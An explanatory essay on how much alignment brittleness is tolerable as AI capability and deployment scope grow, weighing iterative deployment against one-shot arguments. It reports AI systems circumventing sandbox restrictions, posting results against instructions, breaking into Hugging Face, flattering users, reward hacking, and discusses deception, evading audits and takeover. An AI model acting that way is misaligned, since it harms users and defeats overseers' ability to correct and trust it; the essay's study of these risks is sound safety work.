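# How much alignment brittleness is tolerable at each level of AI capability

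## What brittleness is, and what decides how much can be borne

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the aims and behaves in the ways that its developers and users intend. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, align them mostly through training. They reward the behaviour they want, then test the model in situations like those they expect it to meet. The model often behaves well in those situations and worse elsewhere. Brittleness is the tendency of aligned behaviour to fail when conditions differ from those of training and testing.

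No combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to the international expert assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Anyone who uses these systems therefore accepts some brittleness. How much is acceptable depends on the system and its use, and changes as systems grow more capable and people trust them with more.

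OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes an everyday example that involves no attacker. ChatGPT may correctly point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI's explanation was that parts of the safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer.

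*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured a harsher version of the effect. It gave three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) requests they ought to refuse, and had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pressing. An automated classifier rated 85–100% of first replies as safe. Eleven messages after the opening request the share was 38–61%, and after 101 messages it was 15–44%. The simulated user's messages tended to become milder over the long conversations, so the accumulated history seems a likelier cause than mounting pressure. The study used only two requests, three fairly small models and one automated judge, so it is weak evidence about the leading commercial systems. However, the direction of the change agrees with what OpenAI reported about its own systems, and with *The Age of Curiosity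 Meets the Age of AI* (2026), in which models talked with a simulated child. Telling a model the child's age could improve its first answer, but the answers still often got worse as the child asked follow-up questions.

Length is one of many conditions that can differ from training. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) classifies these differences by what changes. The inputs may become unfamiliar while the task stays the same, familiar cases may appear in new proportions, or the right answer to a given input may change. An adversary may also choose inputs to cause an error.

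Safety training tends to instil rules, which makes a change in the right answer hard to handle. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) uses the term "brittle safety" for a model that keeps to the usually safe action after new information has made it harmful, as a fire makes it harmful to keep a security door locked. Across the 12 models tested, accuracy on the unaltered scenarios did not predict this failure. Among models that scored above 90%, brittleness rates ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%. In every such failure, the model acknowledged the change of context but kept to the old action.

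### Fixable failures

A failure is fixable only when someone notices it, people can undo or absorb its effects, and developers correct the cause before it does worse harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that comes close to the pattern. During monitored internal use, a model that works alone for long periods began getting around restrictions on its working environment. The company's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests out of the failures, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. OpenAI could not undo everything, though the remaining harm was small enough to absorb. The model had posted a result publicly against its instructions, and although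 OpenAI soon withdrew the post, other people had already built on it.

Developers can also fail to notice a problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

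Whether a failure counts as reversible depends partly on whose loss is being counted. OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's trouble with long conversations and worked on it, later reporting more than 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI announced further changes for risk that emerges over time in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company can keep repairing the failure, but for a person in acute crisis, the harm from one wrong answer may be irreversible.

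A failure is tolerable because it meets these conditions, not because it is rare. A coding assistant that gets one line in twenty wrong is a nuisance if the program visibly crashes and the programmer fixes the line. An assistant that erases a company's database and its backup once in a million tasks fails far less often, but a single failure could put the company out of business. Rare failures can also be harder to fix, because developers discover them late and have few examples to learn from.

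### Capability, deployment scope and expected harm

Capability is what a system can do. Deployment scope is how many copies of it run, what they are allowed to do, and how much people rely on them. A very capable model in a sealed test environment has almost no scope, while a mediocre one with write access to a hospital's records has a lot. Capability and scope usually rise together, as Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, points out in the discussion under his post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A capable model can also widen its own scope without permission. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to confine it, where earlier models had given up.

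The degree of misalignment is also a separate quantity. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, draws this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in did minimal economic damage, but he argues that a group of agents with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage.

Giving a model wider scope can make its failures more costly even if it fails no more often. Suppose a model ignores a limit set by its user in one task out of 1,000. A firm first uses it as a chat assistant, an employee reads its drafts, and a typical failure wastes two dollars' worth of the employee's time. The firm then gives the model the passwords and keys to its email, servers and bank account, and lets it work alone as an agent. The model still fails in one task out of 1,000, but a typical failure is now a deleted file or a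 wrong payment, and it costs 2,000 dollars.

The basic relation is:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

Over 100,000 tasks, the chat assistant produces about 100 failures and 200 dollars of harm. The agent also produces about 100 failures, and 200,000 dollars of harm. Suppose the firm can bear a loss of 1,000 dollars. Dividing that sum by the number of tasks and by the average harm gives the failure rate it can tolerate, which is one in 200 for the chat assistant and one in 200,000 for the agent. The same model is five times more reliable than it needs to be for chat and 200 times too unreliable to hold the credentials. (Whether any test could demonstrate a rate as low as one in 200,000 is a difficulty of its own.)

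The firm can also reduce the harm each failure causes without changing the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists least privilege and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and interruptibility means being able to stop it midway.

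In practice the failure rate would change as the scope grew. Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. With a one-in-1,000 chance of failure at each step, a task of 500 independent steps has a 39% chance of at least one failure. A brittle model's failure rate also varies between conditions, so its overall rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and in half of all tasks of some unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 1% of the work, the overall rate is about 0.6%. If wider deployment raises that share to 5%, the rate is about 2.6%. A test set without any unusual tasks would give a rate of 0.1% in both cases.

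### When one failure can be unbounded or irreversible

The relation works for harms that are modest, separate and repeatable, the kind an insurer can price. It does not hold when a single failure can do unbounded or irreversible harm.

One difficulty is that the average harm per failure is hard to estimate when rare failures cause most of the harm. Suppose that one failure in a million costs ten billion dollars and every other failure costs two dollars. The true average is about 10,000 dollars. A developer who studies 100,000 failures has roughly a 90% chance of seeing none of the enormous ones, and would then estimate the average at two dollars. If harm has no upper bound, the average may not even be finite. A commenter under Barak's post raised a similar worry about current alignment methods, calling them "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". On that view, improvements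 make very bad failures less likely but don't limit how bad a failure can be.

Multiplying by the number of tasks also assumes that tasks will continue after any failure. If each task carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through a million tasks is about 37%. A low expected loss per task is not very reassuring in this case, because the disaster also ends the benefits that were supposed to outweigh the losses.

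Copies of one model share its flaws, so a new condition that reaches every copy at once can cause many failures together. A hundred failures spread over a year leave time for repairs after each one, but a hundred in one afternoon may be more than anyone can undo.

### Strong guarantees

When a failure can't be repaired afterwards, assurance has to come beforehand, and it can be weaker or stronger. The weakest assurance a developer can offer is that the system passed its tests. Passing is evidence of how the system behaves under the tested conditions, but OpenAI concedes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

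A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Its writers must explain why the test results should carry over to real use and what would limit the damage if they didn't, which gives critics specific steps to challenge.

The far end of the range is a mathematical proof that a system cannot do some specified thing. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test, but it is only as good as those assumptions and the formal description of what counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues separate research on specification, which defines the system's purpose, from research on verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. A proof belongs to verification, so even a flawless one can show that a system meets the wrong specification.

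A strong guarantee is assurance that does not depend on fixing failures after they occur. It can range from a rigorous safety case to a proof, but passing tests alone is not enough.

### What agents do now, and the positions on tolerance

By December 2026 the leading AI agents can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays these figures from an update by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Agents do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI's internal figures show that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four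 hours without help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), as *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports. Even so, AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), and *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes enterprises and customers as rapidly deploying agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

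People disagree about how much brittleness such systems may have. OpenAI and Barak favour releasing systems in small steps and learning from each failure, an approach that best suits low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't do irreparable harm. In a text quoted in the discussion of Barak's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book he was answering, argue that alignment achieved in systems too weak to kill everyone must carry over to systems that could, where there would be no chance to learn from a failure. Developers' frontier safety frameworks are published policies that call for stronger safeguards as capability crosses set thresholds. Amodei would also slow capability development so that prevention can keep up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international agreement that halts dangerous capability advances until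 development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep access to the safe applications they already have.

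## The case for deploying, finding failures and fixing them

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive suddenly, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The company now expects steady progress, in which the first AGI will be one of many increasingly useful systems.

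OpenAI releases its systems in small steps, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It reasons that if progress towards AGI is continuous, experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead came in one jump, today's systems would mostly be practice for that moment, and developers would treat them with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses.

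Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history, Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI seems to have softened its text since, as it called the old caution "disproportionate" when Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* and now calls it "outsized". Brundage has a good point, because a developer can hold a model back for a while and still learn from small releases, and GPT-2 doing little damage doesn't prove that the caution was excessive at the time. Continuous progress is a reason to release models in steps, but it doesn't settle how big those steps should be.

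### How small steps turn failures into repairs

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay invoices, and the agent has an unnoticed flaw that makes it pay the wrong supplier once in 200 payments. If the firm starts by capping each payment at 100 dollars, it has a better than 99% chance of encountering the flaw in the first 1,000 payments, and its expected loss over those payments is at most 500 dollars. With a cap of 100,000 dollars, the expected loss could be as high as 500,000 dollars.

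The firm then repairs the agent, adds the failed payments to its tests and raises the cap to 1,000 dollars. Its main concern is now failures that appear only with larger sums. When a more capable agent becomes available, the firm can have the repaired agent check every payment the new agent makes, whereas its staff could check only a sample. The procedure can't reveal a flaw that appears only above the highest cap yet tried, so each step must be small enough that the firm can afford the first failure at the new level.

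OpenAI offers some evidence that repairs of this kind carry over to real use. The long-running model that got around its restrictions had trouble remembering instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no figures for this comparison, and a model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so the result is only suggestive.

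The argument depends on using models to check other models, because people can't read everything that modern systems produce. OpenAI reports that AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws in a model's answers, but says it has yet to prove that such methods can align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Boaz Barak is fairly hopeful in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks that systems have passed the level at which human supervision alone could keep them safe, and that alignment has kept improving anyway. He connects this to the fact that models have so far shown little scheming (hiding their real aims from their overseers) or collusion with each other, which means developers can use models to monitor other models.

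Barak warns that if models did become schemers, it would be hard to measure their alignment, let alone improve it. He also thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. As the title indicates, his graphs illustrate his intuitions and contain no data.

### What developers can learn before the stakes are final

Barak gives the reasons for his approach in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so lessons learned now will still apply. For the same reason, he doubts that a safety method that shows no sign of working today will succeed later.

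He also rejects the plan of building an AI scientist first and having it solve alignment before anyone deploys powerful agents. Capabilities improve unevenly and many companies compete, so agents will already be at work in high-stakes settings by the time such a scientist exists. He does not expect a single brilliant idea to solve the problem either. In computer security, finding a vulnerability is of little use without a system for delivering the patch, and people can be slow to act on what they know. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020.

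Barak considers detection more important than prevention in truly dangerous settings. Someone who wants to build a weapon can keep rephrasing a question until the model answers, but has to escape detection on every attempt. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question 90% of the time. Over 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of answering at least once. A monitor that flags only 10% of such questions has the same chance of catching at least one. However, detection only helps if it leads to action in time, and some attacks may need only one answer.

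Barak's most contentious claim is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage such a system can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today other countries hold it in check. He thinks aligned systems could likewise contain unaligned ones, as long as the aligned ones have more resources. He accepts that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. The aligned side could also lose its advantage suddenly if it consisted mostly of copies of one model and that model turned out to have a serious flaw.

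Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, makes a narrower argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first use of AI in which a bad enough failure would leave no chance to try again. But he thinks they can learn about alignment from failures before then. Researchers can study alignment failures in toy models, and they know they can't yet meet their own standards for understanding the inside of a model. Christiano also doubts that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Training favours impressive results, so it selects against systems that hold back, and slightly weaker systems should already have revealed slightly weaker versions of any dangerous ability.

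Christiano worries that nothing forces developers to use these lessons. A company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the usual pressure from failed products may not come until it is too late. He expects current plans to need a lot of iteration, and says a clearer plan in advance would be better if the problem turned out to be severe and emerged quickly.

### When good average behaviour is enough

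Christiano had earlier worked out when it is enough to fix failures after they occur. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A brittle system may behave badly on unfamiliar inputs in such a situation, but developers retrain it on those inputs and its behaviour recovers before the losses add up to much.

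The formal version compares the actual system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the value people can expect if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves in an aligned way at every later step. Imagine that the aligned system makes all the decisions, then hand them over to the actual system one at a time. Each handover costs the difference in value between the two systems' outputs at that step, and these costs add up to the whole shortfall:

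total shortfall = sum over all t of [U_t(aligned output) − U_t(actual output)]

Because the total is a plain sum, training that reduces the average loss per decision also reduces the total. The theory of online learning, which studies systems that train on data as it arrives, suggests that the shortfall should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that a single choice of output can change the expected value, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can take a decision into account. Because of the square root, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

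If we treat the formula as an exact limit in dollars, an example shows how much depends on ρ. Suppose a bad decision costs at most 10 dollars and the delay is 100 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the limit is 100,000 dollars, the most that getting every decision wrong could cost. Over 100 million decisions, it is 10 million dollars, or ten cents per decision. If one decision can instead cost ten billion dollars, the limit over the same 100 million decisions is ten quadrillion dollars, which is many times the yearly output of the world economy and too high to be a useful guarantee.

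Christiano acknowledges gaps in the argument. Mathematicians have proved the bound for convex problems, in which gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution, but neural networks aren't convex. He expects something similar to hold for them and would revise his view if experiments showed otherwise. Developers also can't calculate U_t exactly, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear, so they need a good substitute as the training objective.

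The assumption that retraining comes in time fails in a high-stakes setting. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people. If they can, a system's first serious failure might be to disable the process meant to correct it. Christiano presents the low-stakes problem as one part of alignment that researchers can tackle first, with catastrophes as the other part. He doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

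Keeping the stakes of each decision small doesn't always ensure safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of tiny steps. If people can't understand what the AI is doing at each step, the situation can still get steadily worse.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a flawed model, found the failure and fixed it, in a setting that was close to low-stakes. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the release and repair.

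The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then, reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas were widespread, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI published a first explanation on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May.

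OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the encouraging results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

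Afterwards it promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announced an update.

OpenAI restored the old version about five days after first releasing the flattering update. The repair was quick because OpenAI still had that version and because ordinary users can recognise flattery. Users would have had much less to report if they couldn't see the fault. Their approval was also an unreliable guide, since it had probably helped cause the problem, and it then made the update look good in the trial.

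The step was also larger than OpenAI realised. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and moved it from a small trial to general use in two days. People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year before, so the scope of deployment had grown without the company deciding to expand it.

### Bumpers: several checks and another attempt

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wants to catch more failures before release. His essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment in time to predict whether a given attempt will succeed. He proposes that they instead get very good at noticing when an attempt has failed, at least for early AGI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts.

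Developers would train a model in the usual way and audit it several times, using methods that differ as much as possible. Some audits test behaviour, for instance by prompting the model outside its usual role as an assistant. Others use mechanistic interpretability to try to work out what the model's internal computations are doing.

When a check finds signs of misalignment, developers look for the cause. They might run the same test on copies saved at earlier stages of training, or trace which training data contributed most to the behaviour. They then go back to as early a stage as necessary, change whatever seems responsible and train again. Once a model passes, they deploy it gradually and keep monitoring it. If they find a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again.

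If developers don't find the cause of a failure, they could remove a symptom and leave the underlying problem. Bowman gives a modest example from Anthropic's work. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed reward hacking in coding tasks, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting the grading instead of solving the task. Anthropic adjusted the training, which partly fixed the reward hacking.

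Bowman thinks that half a dozen well-made checks should be enough to detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible early AGI, provided they don't share the same blind spots. To evade them, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal states, and also tell real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones. He wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But developers don't always test as well as they could. OpenAI didn't notice its models' shared message board during months of training.

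He concedes that repeated use of the same tests weakens them. Each round discards the models that fail and keeps those that pass, which may include a misaligned model that evades the tests. Suppose half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, 1% produce a misaligned model that evades every test, and the tests catch the rest. About 2% of the models that pass are then misaligned. If alignment is much harder, so that only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model and 1% still produce a misaligned model that evades every test, half of the models that pass are misaligned. In this second case a developer would need 50 attempts on average to get a pass, so a pass after a long run of failures is a reason for suspicion.

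These figures assume each attempt is independent, but developers use the results of one attempt to adjust the next, which could make evasion more common. Bowman suggests that excellent versions of all the checks might hold up for thousands of rounds, while a developer with only two or three checks might get unlucky after a handful. Neither estimate is based on an experiment, and he says the severity of the problem depends partly on how likely misalignment seemed to begin with.

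Researchers can test the checks by building a misaligned model to get past them. If the model gets past, the checks need work. If the checks catch it, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Bowman expects the strategy to stop working when systems become substantially better than people at reasoning. Such systems may be harder to align with existing methods, and the cycle of testing and retraining might then never end. They may also get around the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of, so passing would be weaker evidence that a system is aligned. He says developers who keep failing in the same way should change their plans even before that point. He also acknowledges that the strategy may need more time than competition allows.

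### Resilience outside the model

People other than developers can also make a failure fixable. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, the attempt to prevent dangers before they cause damage, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He favoured anticipation where people could predict the danger well and resilience where they couldn't.

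The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think alignment will always be a brittle defence against misuse, because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving up passwords. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

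They would rely on similar outside defences against misaligned systems. They also expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with more important work.

One objection is that a deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a system's internals and use AI to help detect it. Their argument still depends on trust growing slowly. In 2025 they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they said the speed of adoption needed continued tracking. Fisher's more recent account of companies rapidly deploying agents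 suggests that this condition now holds less well, although many of those agents may be doing fairly unimportant work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to calculating how much catastrophic risk is tolerable. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from many earlier crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model, so experts' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help regardless of whose predictions about AI are right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Some of their other proposals, including open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

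*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) extends the argument, saying that resilience is important for diffuse risks as well as potential catastrophes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of cybersecurity as evidence. Early internet worms gave attackers a large advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Defenders recovered through better patching, rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and automated tools that attackers could also use.

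This is good evidence that societies can adapt to attacks they survive, but weaker evidence about attacks that leave no opportunity to recover. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth, and they say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many organisations. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to resort to restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

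### OpenAI's conditions for changing course

OpenAI has long accepted that continuous deployment might stop making sense. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said the company would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because deployment was helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. OpenAI's 2025 statement says it could instead test a risky model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but keep the model itself private. *Hello World* is stricter about superintelligence, saying that no one should deploy such systems without being able to robustly align and control them.

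On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They still want to build smarter AI, but propose evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going beyond each successive level of capability. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented that this amounted to having no limits.

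Testing a model privately before release is safer only if the tests themselves are safe. After the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI wanted those safeguards in place before it found out what the model would do.

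## The case that one failure may be final

Finding and fixing failures works only if people survive each failure and can still correct its cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that sufficiently capable AI won't give them that chance. He set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points published in 2022. He returned to the central one in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Together the two texts make roughly this argument:

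1. At some point, AI systems will be capable enough to kill everyone if they try.
2. If such a system is misaligned, it will probably do so, and nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
3. Developers therefore have to learn how to align it by working on weaker systems, whose failures people can survive.
4. The powerful system and its situation will differ from the earlier ones in ways that break the methods developers have learned.
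5. Developers can't escape the problem by building only weak systems, because someone else will soon build a strong one.
6. With anything like current methods, the first attempt to align such a system will therefore probably fail, and everyone will die.

Most of the dispute is about whether methods learned on weak systems will keep working. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt it. A system that can't defeat its developers never faces a real choice about whether to do so, and training it to behave well in a pretend version of that choice may produce only a shallow habit. Other problems, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is, can appear only once the system is capable enough. If deception appears about as early as the typical problem, roughly half of all the problems will show up only after it does.

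Researchers can try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps, but says they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the right form and find a solution that still worked on the real problem. He also expects fast gains in capability to break many safeguards at once. His example is that evolution selected humans for having surviving offspring, but they then became clever enough to invent contraception, very quickly by evolution's standards.

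His standard for success is lower than his reputation suggests. He would accept a powerful system that did something important with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people could solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries. So he would tolerate some brittleness in powerful systems, but he thinks current methods would leave too much to meet even this modest standard.

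### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's historical cases are projects whose engineers or planners had prepared carefully. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected to find faults after launch, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage the battery better, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and nobody regained contact.

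Engineers could fix many faults over the radio link, but not a fault in the link itself. AI developers similarly rely on retraining, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down to correct faults. An accident could break these too, and a misaligned AI might have a motive to break them. Some readers objected that engineers could have caught the Viking error by testing the update on a replica on Earth. If so, the error is a poor example of a fault that only the real attempt can reveal, though the loss was still permanent.

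The Mars Observer is a better example of that kind of fault. NASA lost contact with the $813 million probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. It also understood the physics and chemistry involved far better than AI developers understand what happens inside their models.

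Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added another difference in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. Unlike a rocket, a capable AI may try to work out whether it is in a test and behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

The third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to reach the area. In May 1940, German forces got through faster than that, and France fell within weeks, before it could fix the gap in its defences.

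This case bears on OpenAI's argument that gradual progress lets developers learn as they go. The German invasion was also gradual, in the sense that battalions crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't study the first battalion and rebuild its forts before the next one arrived. One commenter made the point using control theory, the study of how to keep systems on course. A system is lost when it drifts faster than its controller can correct it. On this view, whether people can find and fix problems faster than new ones arise matters more than whether AI progresses smoothly.

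### Why one attempt can still succeed

Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that wars are one-shot for both sides, and one side often wins. Germany also had only one attempt in 1940, and its plan worked, so having a single attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. To win a war, a country only has to make fewer mistakes than its enemy, whereas a space probe has to survive heat, vibration, radiation and vacuum. Byrnes thinks the odds depend on how hard the task is and how much conditions differ between the safe tests and the real attempt. He agrees with Yudkowsky that aligning superintelligence is very hard, but the Maginot Line doesn't show that.

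An AI trying to take over might also have only one good chance. Several commenters thought people were still at a disadvantage, because an AI whose first attempt went unnoticed could try something else, while people couldn't recover from an attempt that succeeded. Even a failed attempt could be disastrous if, for example, it released an engineered virus. One commenter worried that a series of feeble attempts would convince people that AI takeover was nothing to fear, while later systems learned from the failures.

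Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, gave figures on how often first attempts work. Up to about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (very small satellites made largely from standard parts) never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%. Wagner gives much of the credit to a few serious companies that launched many copies of one design, and to suppliers whose parts had already flown on other satellites, so that a university team using those parts was in effect no longer making a first attempt.

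Being a first attempt is therefore a matter of degree, as Kokotajlo also argues. The first rocket to reach orbit encountered conditions that no earlier rocket had. If ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts to the space station and back, the eleventh flight differs only in who is on board. New AI models tend to differ more from their predecessors than the eleventh capsule does, because developers combine many changes to architecture and training in each one.

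### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, distinguished between facing a critical try and expecting it to go badly. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, because you wouldn't live to learn from your mistake if it were poisoned, but it is hardly worrying. People also get some very complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The fear that no safe practice will be similar enough for AI is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

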